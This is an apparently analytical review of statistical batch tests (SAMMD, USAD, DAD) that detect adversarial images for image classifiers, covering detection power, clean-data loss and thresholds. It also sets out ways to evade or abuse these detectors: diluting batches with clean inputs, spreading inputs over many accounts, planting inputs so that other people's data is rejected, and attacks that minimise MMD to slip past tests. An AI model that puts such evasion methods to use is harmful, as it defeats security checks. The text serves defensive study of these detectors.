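An attacker may be able to reduce the total variation without making the attack less successful. Suppose an attack has a total variation of 1 and causes 95% error on a classifier with 5% clean error. Under the theorem's bound, the error could stay at 95% until the total variation fell below 0.90. At 0.30, the error can be at most 35%.

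The actual risk can be low even when the cap is high. If someone set one corner pixel of every clean image to a value it never normally takes, the total variation would be 1 and the theorem would allow an error rate of 100%, but the classifier would probably give the same answers as before.

Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much effectiveness an attack loses by evading a given detector. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022) found that adversarial examples crafted jointly can pass statistical detectors, including SAMMD, and still fool the classifier. This is consistent with the theorem, since such examples can be far from clean data in total variation but differ very little from it under the detector's kernel. The finding also suggests that the 61.34% success rate reflects the particular attack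 Gao and colleagues tried more than a loss common to all evasive attacks.

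## What a verdict on the whole batch costs

An attacker can weaken a batch test simply by mixing adversarial inputs with clean ones. This brings the batch closer to clean data, and if the test still rejects it, the defender loses the clean inputs too.

Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues raise this second problem as a limitation of SADD. A defender who discards a rejected batch loses its clean inputs and the useful content of the adversarial ones, which differ only slightly from clean originals. The researchers argue that this loss matters most where good data are scarce, for example in medical images of rare diseases.

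Scarce data may also be more likely to trigger the test. If a hospital's reference set contains mostly common conditions, a clean batch of scans showing a rare disease follows a different distribution, and a powerful test will tend to reject it. The objection is weaker if the defender can collect the inputs again, or examines rejected batches more closely instead of deleting them.

### How clean inputs dilute the signal

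Let A be the distribution of adversarial inputs and π the adversarial fraction of the batch. If the remaining inputs come from the clean distribution P, the batch as a whole follows the mixture Q = (1 − π)P + πA. A mean embedding is an average, so the embedding of the mixture is

μ_Q = (1 − π)μ_P + πμ_A.

Subtracting μ_P from both sides gives μ_Q − μ_P = π(μ_A − μ_P), and squaring the length gives

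MMD²(P, Q) = π² · MMD²(P, A).

This holds for any fixed kernel. With an adversarial fraction of 0.2, MMD² is 4% of its value for an all-adversarial batch.

The test rejects when the estimate exceeds a threshold that falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of both the reference set and the batch. If the signal drops to 4%, n must be about 25 times larger to lower the threshold by the same factor. The power formula leads to the same result. Its σ₁ shrinks roughly in proportion to π, so power depends on n and π almost entirely through √n · π. A defender who could detect a batch of 50 inputs that were all adversarial would need a batch of about 1,250 if only 20% were adversarial, and that batch would contain 250 adversarial inputs.

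If k of the n inputs in a batch are adversarial, √n · π equals k/√n. The number of adversarial inputs needed for detection therefore grows with the square root of the batch size, so an attacker can hide twice as many in a batch four times as large.

Enlarging only the batch helps much less. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar law for their own statistics in terms of the effective sample size nm/(n + m), where n is the size of the reference set and m that of the batch. If the adversarial fraction halves, detection takes about four times the effective sample size, which can't exceed n however large the batch is. With 100 reference images and a batch of 50, the effective size is 33, so even an unlimited batch would only triple it. That would compensate for a drop in the adversarial fraction from 1 to about 0.58 at most.

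### Rejection rates on mixed batches

Grosse and colleagues had already found that rejections became rarer as they added clean inputs. Zhou and colleagues measured this effect on CIFAR-10, using PGD images with a budget of 4/255, a ResNet-18 classifier and batches of 50. The table shows the share of batches that each test rejected over 1,000 repetitions. USAD combines two statistics, one for how spread out the batch's features are and one for how they respond to added noise. The table also shows results for each statistic alone. MMDAgg, MMD-FUSE and MMD-DUAL are MMD tests that combine several kernels.

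| Test | 0% clean | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAMMD | 0.828 | 0.620 | 0.344 | 0.196 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
| MMD-FUSE | 0.908 | 0.682 | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| MMD-DUAL | 1.000 | 0.990 | 0.806 | 0.274 | 0.068 | 0.040 |
| MMDAgg | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.548 | 0.096 | 0.050 |
| Noise response alone | 0.996 | 0.952 | 0.356 | 0.142 | 0.066 | 0.056 |
| USAD | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.350 | 0.038 |
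| Feature spread alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.778 | 0.060 |

The rows for MMDAgg and MMD-FUSE may be swapped. Elsewhere in the paper, with the same settings and no clean inputs, MMDAgg rejected 91% of batches and MMD-FUSE rejected 100%.

SAMMD loses most of its power by the time half the batch is clean. With ten adversarial images among 50, it rejects the batch about as often as when there are none. The π² law predicts this decline fairly well. If the reference set held 100 images, as in several of the paper's other experiments, a batch of 50 with 20% clean inputs should be about as detectable as an all-adversarial batch of 27, and one with 40% clean inputs as a batch of 14. Interpolating between SAMMD's published rates for small all-adversarial batches gives predicted rejection rates of 60% and 36%, and the observed rates were 62% and 34%.

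Feature spread holds up much better, and a formula in the same paper suggests why. Define the spread V of a distribution as 1 minus the average similarity between two of its members, using a Gaussian kernel on their features. Then

V_Q − V_P = π [ (V_A − V_P) + (1 − π) · MMD²(P, A) ].

The last term appears because a batch made of two separate groups is more spread out than either group alone. As π falls, the factor (1 − π) grows and partly offsets the dilution. The formula also implies a blind spot when adversarial features are less spread out than clean ones, because the two terms in the bracket then have opposite signs and can cancel at a particular fraction. An attacker who could control both the spread and the mix might aim for that fraction.

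When 80% of the batch is clean, USAD rejects less than half as often as its spread statistic does alone. The noise statistic has almost no power at that level, so including it probably adds more variation than signal.

SAMMD did better on mixtures in 2021 because the conditions were far more favourable than those in the table. Gao and colleagues used PGD images with a larger budget, 8/255, and sets of 500. By the π² law, making both sets ten times larger gives the same power at an adversarial fraction about 3.2 times smaller, before counting the effect of the larger budget.

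Zhou and colleagues also went below 20% adversarial, again at a budget of 8/255, with a fixed reference set of 100 images. These are USAD's rejection rates:

| Adversarial fraction | Batch of 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.650 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.928 | 0.961 |
| 5% | 0.150 | 0.273 | 0.319 | 0.366 | 0.396 |
| 2% | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.111 |
| 1% | 0.044 | 0.089 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.067 |
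| *Effective sample size* | *33* | *50* | *67* | *83* | *91* |

The team rounded the number of adversarial images down, so the batch of 50 with a nominal 1% adversarial fraction contains none, and its rejection rate is a false-alarm rate. SAMMD's rejection rate stayed between 0 and 0.078 in every combination, which is no better than chance. MMD-DUAL, the best of the MMD tests, reached 0.578 when 10% of the images were adversarial and never exceeded 0.144 at 5%.

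The rates level off because making the batch 20 times larger raises the effective sample size from 33 to only 91, as the last row of the table shows. With a batch of 50, USAD has a power of 0.650 at 10%. To match that at 5%, the defender would need an effective size of about 133, which is impossible with 100 reference images, and USAD's rate at 5% never gets near 0.650. A larger reference set should help a great deal. With 1,000 reference images and a batch of 1,000, the effective size would be 500, enough by the same law to match the 0.650 at a fraction of about 2.6%. But the reference images all have to be clean and representative, which is hard to arrange in fields where data are scarce.

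### From rejection rates to lost data

Suppose the defender discards every rejected batch and passes every accepted one to the classifier. The table below converts the rejection rates for batches of 50 into average losses per batch.

| Clean and adversarial inputs | Clean discarded, SAMMD | Adversarial admitted, SAMMD | Clean discarded, USAD | Adversarial admitted, USAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 50 | 0 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 |
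| 10 and 40 | 6.2 | 15.2 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 and 30 | 6.9 | 19.7 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 and 20 | 5.9 | 16.1 | 27 | 2 |
| 40 and 10 | 2.1 | 9.5 | 14 | 6.5 |
| 50 and 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

With 30 clean and 20 adversarial inputs in a batch, SAMMD discards 5.9 clean inputs on average and admits 16.1 adversarial ones, whereas USAD discards 27 and admits 2. USAD is clearly the better detector, but when rejected batches are discarded, a more powerful test loses more clean data from mixed batches, which worsens the problem that Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues describe.

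Whichever test is used, rejecting a batch discards (1 − π)/π clean inputs for each adversarial input it stops, where π is the fraction of the batch that is adversarial. The ratio is 1.5 when π is 40%, 4 at 20%, 9 at 10% and 99 at 1%. A defender who knew π would reject the batch only if admitting one adversarial input did more harm than losing that many clean ones. Losing 9 clean inputs may be a minor loss for a system that unlocks doors by face recognition, but it may be far too much for a collection of rare-disease scans.

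The test doesn't measure the fraction π of the batch that is adversarial. MMD² is π² times a value that depends on the unknown attack, so an MMD² of 0.01 could come from an all-adversarial batch or from a batch with one adversarial input in ten and an attack value 100 times as large. The defender has to decide whether to reject the batch without knowing whether that would discard nine clean inputs for each adversarial one or none at all.

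The test also discards clean data when there is no attack. At α = 0.05, an all-clean stream of 10,000 inputs loses about 500 on average, whatever the batch size, but the total varies more with larger batches. With batches of 50, it will usually fall within about 150 of the average. With ten batches of 1,000, there is a 60% chance of losing nothing and a 40% chance of losing at least 1,000 inputs.

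If attacks are rare, these false alarms account for most of what the defender discards. Suppose 10 of 1,000 batches contain adversarial inputs and the test has a power of 0.9. It will reject about 9 of them along with about 50 clean ones, so about 85% of the discarded batches are clean. Lowering α reduces the number of clean batches discarded but also reduces power.

Per-input detectors have a similar problem when attacks are rare. Zhou and colleagues point out that if 1% of 1,000 inputs are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate flags about 50 clean inputs, although only 10 inputs are adversarial. But the defender loses only those 50 clean inputs, while rejecting all 1,000 as one batch would discard 990.

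### Who shares a batch with whom

The same inputs can produce very different results depending on how the defender groups them. Suppose 50 of 5,000 inputs are adversarial and the defender tests them in batches of 50. If all the adversarial inputs fall into one batch, USAD's measured rates imply that it stops all 50 and discards about 190 clean inputs through false alarms on the other 99 batches. If they are spread evenly over five batches, USAD stops about 18 and discards about 250 clean inputs. If each is in a different batch, USAD rejects those batches at about its false-alarm rate, so it lets 47 or 48 adversarial inputs through and still discards about 245 clean ones. SAMMD would stop about 41 adversarial inputs in the first case and fewer than 3 in the other two.

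Grouping inputs by sender or upload session gives a defender an advantage over pooling all traffic, because it concentrates an attacker's inputs in fewer batches. The attacker can respond by using many accounts or by sending mostly ordinary inputs from each one.

Overlapping batches can also increase the loss of clean data. Zhou and colleagues mention that these detectors can be run on a sliding window over the stream of inputs. If a window of 50 advances ten inputs at a time, each input falls into five windows. A defender who discards an input whenever any of its windows fails will lose more than 5% of clean data, because each input has five chances to be part of a false alarm.

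Someone could also deliberately plant adversarial inputs in shared batches to get other people's inputs rejected. No experiment tested this, but the rejection rates allow an estimate. Under USAD, planting 20 adversarial images alongside 30 clean ones would get 27 of the clean images rejected on average. Planting 100 in a batch of 1,000 would get about 865 of the other images rejected.

Such a saboteur has an easier task than an ordinary attacker, because the planted inputs only need to look unlike the reference set. They don't have to fool the classifier or stay within a perturbation budget. Making each input stranger helps only up to a point, because MMD² with a Gaussian kernel can't exceed 2. Beyond that point, the saboteur can strengthen the signal only by planting more inputs.

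### Detecting contamination without finding it

Evidence can be strong enough to reject a batch without identifying any particular input as adversarial, because evidence too weak to flag any single input can add up across the batch.

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied this situation for samples of numbers. Most of the numbers come from a standard normal distribution, but a small unknown fraction may come from one with a higher mean. The problem is to decide whether that fraction is zero. One of their motivating examples is detecting a biological weapon early, when a few places report slightly more of some symptom but no single place stands out.

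In one simulation, 1,000 numbers in a million have a mean of 2.04 instead of 0. Unaffected numbers outnumber affected ones by more than 100 to 1 near 2.04, where the affected numbers are most common. Above about 4.07, the expected counts are 23 unaffected numbers and about 21 affected ones. The total of 44 is more than four standard deviations above the 23 expected without contamination, so the batch is clearly contaminated. But removing all 44 would discard about as many unaffected numbers as affected ones, and would leave about 979 of the 1,000 affected numbers in the batch.

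Donoho and Jin show how large the shift must be in general for detection to be possible. Suppose the affected fraction is n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the shift is √(2r log n). For large samples and β up to 3/4, detection is possible when r exceeds β − 1/2.

Identifying which numbers are affected takes a larger shift than detecting that some are. If we pick every number above a cut-off of √(2q log n), roughly n^(1−q) unaffected numbers will exceed it, so most of the numbers picked are affected only if q is greater than β. The cut-off must also be below the shift, or it will miss most of the affected numbers, so q must be less than r. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than β. At β = 0.6, detection therefore requires r above 0.1 and identification requires r above 0.6. In a sample of a million, where about 250 numbers would be affected, these thresholds are shifts of about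 1.7 and 4.1 standard deviations.

These boundaries don't transfer directly to SADD because images are not independent normal numbers, but the qualitative point still holds. When individual signals are strong, a per-input detector can find the adversarial inputs, and the defender has little need for a batch verdict. A batch test adds most when those signals are weak, which is also when nobody can reliably tell which inputs to remove.

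Zhou and colleagues deliberately accept this trade-off. They suggest running a per-input detector on batches that the test has flagged, and they also rank inputs by their contribution to the statistic, though the ranking carries no guarantee for individual inputs. If a flagged batch of 50 contains 30 clean inputs, a per-input detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would remove only 1 or 2 of them, while rejecting the batch would remove all 30. Whether the detector would also remove the 20 adversarial inputs depends on how strong their individual signals are.

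Donoho and Jin also show that an average detects rare contamination poorly. When fewer than about √n of the numbers are affected, their effect is lost in the chance variation of any sum over the sample. The π² law contains the same square root because MMD is built from averages. Donoho and Jin's alternative, higher criticism, starts with a p-value for each number. At every significance level up to some limit, it compares the share of p-values below that level with the share expected by chance, then takes the largest standardised excess. The name comes from John Tukey's story of a young psychologist who reported 11 significant results at the 5% level from 250 tests, when chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

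Higher criticism succeeds wherever the best possible test would, without knowing the fraction of shifted values or the size of the shift. A defender could apply it to the p-values from a per-input detector and might then detect sparser contamination than MMD can. Discarding those sparser batches would throw away even more clean inputs for each adversarial input stopped, with 99 lost for each one when 1% of the batch is adversarial.

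### Splitting a flagged batch

A rejected batch can be divided and its parts tested separately, keeping those that pass, but a two-sample test has less power on smaller groups. Dividing works well for pooled blood tests because one infected sample can turn a whole pool positive, and a smaller pool is at least as easy to test.

If a random split sends half of the adversarial inputs to each side, both k and n halve, and the signal k/√n falls by about 29%. After three such splits, it is 35% of its original strength. These figures assume that the reference set shrinks along with the batch. If the full reference set is kept, the signal falls less.

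Suppose a defender divides a rejected batch of 200 inputs, 20 of them adversarial, into four groups of 50 with five adversarial inputs each. USAD's measured rejection rate for groups like these is about 65%. The defender would then discard about 117 clean inputs instead of 180, but would admit about 7 adversarial ones. That saves 9 clean inputs for every adversarial input admitted, the same as the ratio of clean to adversarial inputs in the original batch. Randomly splitting a batch into equally mixed groups is therefore no better than rejecting fewer whole batches.

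Retesting also weakens the false-alarm guarantee, because only batches that already looked unusual are retested. Suppose every clean input has a standard normal score and the test rejects a batch when its average score is in the top 5% of what chance produces. If a clean batch fails this test, each half has about a 39% chance of failing too. Drawing a new reference set would not fix this, since the unusual inputs are in the batch. The defender can still save some clean data by keeping the halves that pass, but a second rejection is much weaker evidence of an attack than its p-value suggests.

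Splitting a batch helps when it separates the adversarial inputs from the clean ones. If all the adversarial inputs end up in one half, k stays the same while n halves, so the signal in that half rises by about 41%. A random split will almost never put all 20 adversarial inputs in the same half, but a split by sender or time of arrival might, if the attack came from one account or in a single burst.

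## Denoising a flagged batch instead of discarding it (2025)

A defender can try to repair a rejected batch instead of discarding it. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues do this in DAD, their distributional-discrepancy-based adversarial defence. DAD runs an MMD test on each batch and sends the batches that pass straight to the classifier. The others first go through a denoiser, a neural network that tries to undo the attacker's changes, so every input gets a label. The risk bound motivated this design because it limits the error rate on inputs whose distribution is close to that of clean ones.

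### Training the kernel and the denoiser

DAD's kernel has the same form as SAMMD's. The team tuned it for test power on clean and adversarial training images and then froze it. DAD can therefore use the whole incoming batch for the test, while SAMMD uses half of every batch for retuning. But freezing the kernel gives up whatever protection SAMMD's retuning offered against informed attackers.

With the kernel fixed, the DDAD preprint trains the denoiser by repeating these steps:

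1. Take a group of clean images with their labels (500 at a time for CIFAR-10, 128 for ImageNet).
2. Attack them to produce adversarial copies.
3. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the copies.
4. Pass the noisy copies through the denoiser, which returns images of the same size.
5. Adjust the denoiser to lower the sum MMD²(clean images, denoised images) + 0.01 × the classifier's loss on the denoised images.

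If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise in step 3 has a standard deviation of about 64 brightness levels, while the attack on CIFAR-10 changes each value by at most 8 levels. Removing the noise lowered accuracy on adversarial CIFAR-10 images from 67.53% to 65.31%.

The MMD term alone would not be enough, because a denoiser could bring the MMD to zero while turning every truck into a convincing cat and every cat into a convincing truck. The classification loss prevents this by comparing each denoised image with its own label.

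The team trained the kernel and the denoiser on examples from the minimum-margin attack, a faster alternative to AutoAttack, to keep the attacks reserved for testing out of the training data. Training both took 56 minutes on two A100 graphics cards for CIFAR-10 and about ten hours on four for ImageNet.

### Routing a batch

When a batch arrives, the defender computes the MMD² between it and a reference set of clean images kept out of training. If the value is below a threshold, the whole batch goes to the classifier unchanged. Otherwise, it goes through the denoiser first. The preprint gives thresholds of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet.

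The team chose these thresholds from results on validation data, not with a permutation test. It states a maximum false-alarm rate of 5%, but a fixed threshold doesn't guarantee that rate. The MMD estimate is noisier for small batches, so small clean batches are more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy became stable only at around 100 images per batch, and the main experiments used batches of 100.

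DAD runs quickly. It processed the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one A100, or about 3 milliseconds per image, and took about 4 milliseconds per ImageNet image on two cards. EPS-AD, which needs a diffusion model, took 2.4 seconds per ImageNet image, though on a slower card.

### Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The team compared DAD with adversarial training and with adversarial purification, which cleans every input before classification. The best recent purification methods use a diffusion model. The table shows the preprint's clean accuracy and robust accuracy, the percentage of adversarial inputs labelled correctly. It includes only the most robust baseline of each kind for each setting. The classifiers are a WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

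| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training (clean / robust) | Purification (clean / robust) | DAD (clean / robust) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 87.51 / 63.38 | 90.16 / 55.82 | 94.16 / 67.53 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 91.79 / 78.80 | 90.16 / 83.59 | 94.16 / 84.38 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 64.02 / 34.96 | 70.74 / 42.15 | 78.61 / 53.85 |

DAD leads in every column, most clearly on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its lead in robust accuracy over the best adversarially trained model shrank from four points to one with a larger classifier.

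The robust accuracy figures come from different attacks. The adversarially trained classifiers faced AutoAttack, because they had seen PGD during training. The purification methods faced PGD with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws so the defence's own noise doesn't distort it. The team tried versions of both attacks against DAD and reported the PGD result, which was worse for DAD. Whether the comparison is fair therefore depends on how strong that attack was.

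### One route for the whole batch

DAD denoises flagged batches instead of discarding them, but it still flags whole batches, so any clean images in them are denoised too. When Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues sent every batch through the denoiser, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.07%, compared with 94.16% when clean batches went straight to the classifier. Accuracy on clean images therefore drops by about nine points when their batch is flagged. The team describes DAD's clean accuracy as nearly unaffected, which is true only of batches that aren't flagged.

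A nine-point drop in clean accuracy is still much better than losing the images. In the earlier example of a saboteur who planted 20 adversarial images among 30 clean ones, USAD rejected 27 of the clean images on average. If the defender denoised the batch instead, the classifier would make about three extra mistakes on those 30 images. Denoising also makes false alarms less harmful. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of clean batches would lower average clean accuracy by less than half a point, so a defender who denoises can use a more sensitive threshold than one who discards.

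One advantage of discarding an adversarial input is that it can't produce a wrong answer. DAD labels every adversarial input and, even in its own reported results, gets about a third of them wrong on CIFAR-10. That error rate may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a system that unlocks doors should probably reject flagged inputs.

The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 batches that mix clean and adversarial images, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The middle column gives the accuracy when the denoiser processes every image, calculated as a weighted average of its accuracy on clean images (85.07%) and adversarial ones (71.76%).

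| Adversarial share | DAD | Denoising every batch | Best adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.16 | 85.07 | 87.51 |
| 10% | 91.22 | 83.74 | 85.10 |
| 20% | 87.15 | 82.41 | 82.68 |
| 30% | 81.77 | 81.08 | 80.27 |
| 40% | 79.94 | 79.75 | 77.86 |
| 50% | 77.78 | 78.42 | 75.45 |
| 70% | 74.22 | 75.75 | 70.62 |
| 100% | 67.53 | 71.76 | 63.38 |

DAD's accuracy drops fastest as the share of adversarial images in a batch rises from 10% to 30%. The team explains that batches with few adversarial images usually pass the test, but from about 30% the test flags them and the clean images go through the denoiser too. At 40%, DAD is barely more accurate than denoising everything, and from 50% it is less accurate.

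The test therefore helps when most traffic is clean. If every batch were either all clean or all adversarial, DAD would have higher average accuracy than the denoiser alone as long as fewer than about 68% of batches were adversarial. It is less clear why DAD does four points worse than the denoiser alone on fully adversarial batches. Some of those batches may have passed the test, or the two attacks may have differed in strength.

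The 91.22% accuracy in the 10% row looks too high. The clean images in such a batch can contribute at most 84.74 points, so reaching 91.22 requires correct labels on at least 65% of the adversarial images. But more than half of these batches must have skipped the denoiser, because otherwise the clean images would have lost too much accuracy. The ordinary classifier, with no defence, apparently labelled most of the adversarial images correctly.

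The likely reason is that the attacker had prepared the images for the denoiser. An attacker who expected a mostly clean batch to pass detection would target the ordinary classifier instead, and could bring its accuracy on the adversarial images close to zero. If 10% of the images were adversarial, overall accuracy would then be about 85%, roughly the same as that of the best adversarially trained classifier. At 20%, if the batches still passed, it would be about 75%, seven points below that classifier's accuracy.

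The team also tried DAD with an adversarially trained classifier, which gives some protection against adversarial images in batches that DAD doesn't flag. The combination had higher robust accuracy than that classifier alone, by up to five points when every image was adversarial. But with 10% adversarial images, its accuracy was only 69% to 73%, compared with 91% for DAD with an ordinary classifier.

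Treating each image separately would avoid sending the whole batch down the same route. Diffusion-based purification does this by adding noise to an image and then removing it, but the usual versions add the same amount to every image. Sun and colleagues instead set the amount from each image's expected perturbation score, so that images resembling clean ones get less. In *How to Improve Model Robustness?*, a talk on both methods, Zhang (2025) lists the remaining drawbacks of Sun and colleagues' approach: it still adds some noise to clean images, it is slow, and it needs a trained diffusion model.

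### How much depends on the threshold

The same talk describes the tuned MMD as 0 for equal distributions and 1 for different ones. On ImageNet, the real values are nowhere near 1. This is how the DDAD preprint's ImageNet results vary with the threshold:

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 and 0.015 | 76.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.020 and 0.025 | 78.61% | 53.75% |
| 0.030 to 0.050 | 78.61% | 0.46% |

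When the MMD² threshold rises from 0.025 to 0.030, robust accuracy falls from 53.75% to 0.46%. Nearly every attacked batch goes to the denoiser at the lower threshold and skips it at the higher one, so nearly all attacked batches must have an MMD² between these two values.

There isn't much room to lower the threshold either. At 0.015, clean accuracy is two points lower, presumably because the test then flags some clean batches. The chosen threshold of 0.02 works for the data in this experiment, but a small change in the incoming images or in the attack could put batches on the wrong side of it. Setting the threshold too high removes the protection altogether, which is much worse than losing two points of clean accuracy, so a cautious defender would choose 0.010.

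The CIFAR-10 results look far more stable. Clean accuracy stays at 94.16% for every threshold from 0.05 to 1.00. Robust accuracy at 8/255 stays at 66.98% up to 0.70 and falls only to 64.75% at 1.00. (These figures differ slightly from the main results, which average five runs.)

But this stability applies to fully adversarial batches. MMD² can't exceed 2 with this kernel, and under the π² law it scales with the square of the adversarial fraction. Ignoring sampling error, a batch that is 30% adversarial can therefore reach at most 0.18, and a batch that is less than half adversarial can't reach the stated threshold of 0.5. Yet the team reports that the test flagged batches once they were about 30% adversarial.

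A threshold of 0.05 would fit that report much better. If an all-adversarial batch has an MMD² between 0.7 and 2, a mixed batch would reach 0.05 when 16% to 27% of it is adversarial, which is where DAD's accuracy drops in the table of mixed batches. The preprint also uses 0.05 in its description of the attack. Whichever value the experiment used, 0.05 is the better choice for a defender because it detects much smaller adversarial fractions and didn't reduce clean accuracy in these tests.

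### An attack that makes detection easier

An attacker who knows about DAD can succeed in two ways. The altered batch can pass the test and fool the ordinary classifier, or fail the test and still fool the classifier after denoising. The first should be easier, because attacks on an undefended classifier almost always work. The attacker only has to keep the MMD low at the same time.

The preprint's pseudocode for its adaptive attack does something else:

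1. Start with the clean images.
2. Compute the MMD² between the altered images and their clean originals.
3. If it is below 0.05, compute the classification loss with the ordinary classifier. Otherwise, add noise, denoise the images, and compute the loss on the result.
4. Move each pixel value a small step in the direction that increases MMD² + 0.01 × the classification loss, then return any value that has left the budget to its limit.
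5. Repeat, averaging the gradient over 20 noise draws each time. The CIFAR-10 attack takes 200 steps and the ImageNet attack 20.

Step 4 increases the MMD, so part of the attack's objective is to make the batch easier to detect, and the classification loss has a weight of only 0.01. This contradicts the preprint's own theoretical argument that an attacker must reduce the discrepancy to get past the detector. In their adaptive attack on USAD, Zhou and colleagues instead subtract the detection statistic from the classification loss, so the attack lowers the statistic as it fools the classifier.

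The mistake probably comes from reversing the denoiser's training objective, since attackers often try to maximise whatever a defence minimises. The denoiser is trained to minimise MMD² + 0.01 × the loss, with the MMD computed on the images it produces. The attack's objective uses the MMD of the input images instead. A high MMD on those images sends the batch to the denoiser, which the attacker should want to avoid.

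The CIFAR-10 results suggest that the experiments used the attack as written, though the pseudocode could contain a sign error that the experiments didn't share. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was identical at every threshold from 0.05 to 0.70, which suggests that no attacked batch had an MMD² between those values. If so, the flagged batches were all above 0.70, while clean batches stayed below 0.05. An attack that was trying to evade the test would be unlikely to leave batches that far above the clean ones.

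The attack may also have targeted the wrong route through the defense. Under the Euclidean limit on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.50 increased robust accuracy from 73.40% to 84.38%. If the team tested the same images at each threshold, the gain came from batches that now skipped the denoiser. On ImageNet, skipping the denoiser greatly reduced robust accuracy.

Both results could be explained if the attack always used the 0.05 in step 3. The Euclidean batches on CIFAR-10 that changed route had an MMD² between 0.10 and 0.50, so the attack would have aimed them at the denoiser, and the ordinary classifier classified them well. The ImageNet batches had an MMD² below 0.030, so the attack would have aimed them at the ordinary classifier without accounting for the denoiser. In that case, the 84.38% on CIFAR-10 and the 53.85% on ImageNet both come from attacks aimed at the wrong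 route.

The robust figures are therefore best read as measuring how well the denoiser works on batches the detector has flagged. They are useful for judging DAD against attackers who don't know about the test. The transfer experiments support this reading, because the attacker had no access to the defended classifier. DAD correctly labelled 80% to 81% of PGD images made against four other networks at 8/255, and only slightly fewer at 12/255. But the figures don't show how DAD performs against an attacker who tries to pass the test.

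### What an evasive attack could do

Kaya and colleagues had already built such an attack three years before DAD. Their statistical indistinguishability attack alters a batch of images together and lowers the sum

γ · MMD(clean images, altered images) + the loss for the attacker's chosen labels.

The weight γ sets how much evading detection counts in the attack's objective. The MMD term uses a network's internal features. The clean images come from the classes the attacker wants the classifier to report, so that the altered batch's mix of classes doesn't reveal the attack. Because the MMD is differentiable, PGD can lower both terms at once.

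Kaya and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50 and a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255. SAMMD detected ordinary PGD images every time with samples of 30. When the new attack targeted the semantic features that SAMMD uses, the detection rate fell to 1%, even with samples of 100, and nearly all the images still fooled the classifier.

MMD tests on most of the network's earlier layers still detected these images 80% to 100% of the time. Kaya and colleagues therefore included every layer in the attack. The network still assigned the attacker's chosen label to about 97% of the images, and tests on individual layers detected at most 3% of 100-image samples. SAMMD detected 6% of 300-image samples, barely above its nominal false-alarm rate.

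Evading detection did eventually weaken the attack, as Gao and colleagues had argued. When the weight γ was raised from 32 to 128, SAMMD detected only 0.3% of samples of 300, but the attack's success rate fell to 58%. An attacker has no reason to raise γ that high, though, because a weight of 32 already gets past the test.

DAD's detector should be easier to evade than SAMMD because it uses the same kind of features but with a fixed kernel. Its CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.5 is also at least ten times what a 5% test would require, since clean batches stay below 0.05. On ImageNet, the attacked batches were only slightly above the threshold, even though the attack, as written, was raising their MMD. Lowering their MMD by a third would have gotten all of them past the test.

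DAD does not protect a batch that passes its test. If Kaya and colleagues' attack worked as well on DAD as it did on SAMMD, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would be close to 3%, not 67.53%. Denoising every batch would remove this weakness, because there would be no test to evade. Clean accuracy would fall by nine points, but the attacker would have to defeat the denoiser, which still labelled 71.76% of adversarial images correctly in the team's own test.

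## Tests of spread and noise response for small batches (2026)

SAMMD and DAD both use MMD to compare the average features of a batch with those of clean data, and they lose power quickly as batches shrink. Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is the wrong statistic because adversarial examples differ from clean ones mainly in how widely their features spread and how much those features change when noise is added to the input. Their test, USAD, measures these two properties. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, it detected every batch of ten adversarial images, while SAMMD detected fewer than a third.

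### Why spread might be easier to detect

To support this diagnosis, Zhou and colleagues computed the MMD and the feature spread (1 minus the average similarity within the batch) for many clean and adversarial batches. Feature spread clearly separated the two kinds of batch, but their MMD values overlapped heavily.

The team's explanation is that MMD detects only movements of the mean embedding, and that an attack can change the spread without moving it. This is not quite right. With a characteristic kernel, any difference between two distributions moves the mean embedding, so MMD would detect it with enough data. For a Gaussian kernel, the spread also depends only on the mean embedding. The average similarity between two members of P is ‖μ_P‖², so the spread is

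V_P = 1 − ‖μ_P‖².

The difference between two spreads is at most twice the MMD under the same kernel, so the spread cannot change unless the mean embedding does.

The claim is plausible for small samples. A mean embedding can be pictured as an arrow that averages one arrow per input. The more spread out the inputs' features are, the more their arrows cancel and the shorter the average is. MMD measures the distance between the tips of the clean data's average arrow and the batch's, while a test of spread compares only their lengths. With few inputs, the position of each tip is uncertain in every direction. All of that uncertainty adds noise to the MMD estimate, but much of it hardly affects the lengths. A test of spread can therefore need fewer inputs than MMD to detect an attack that mainly shortens the batch's arrow.

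Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022) provide independent theoretical support for the idea that MMD wastes some of the available information. In *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, they prove that the usual MMD test is not optimal at detecting small differences, and they modify it to account for how the data vary in different directions. Their result doesn't show that spread is the best thing to measure for adversarial images.

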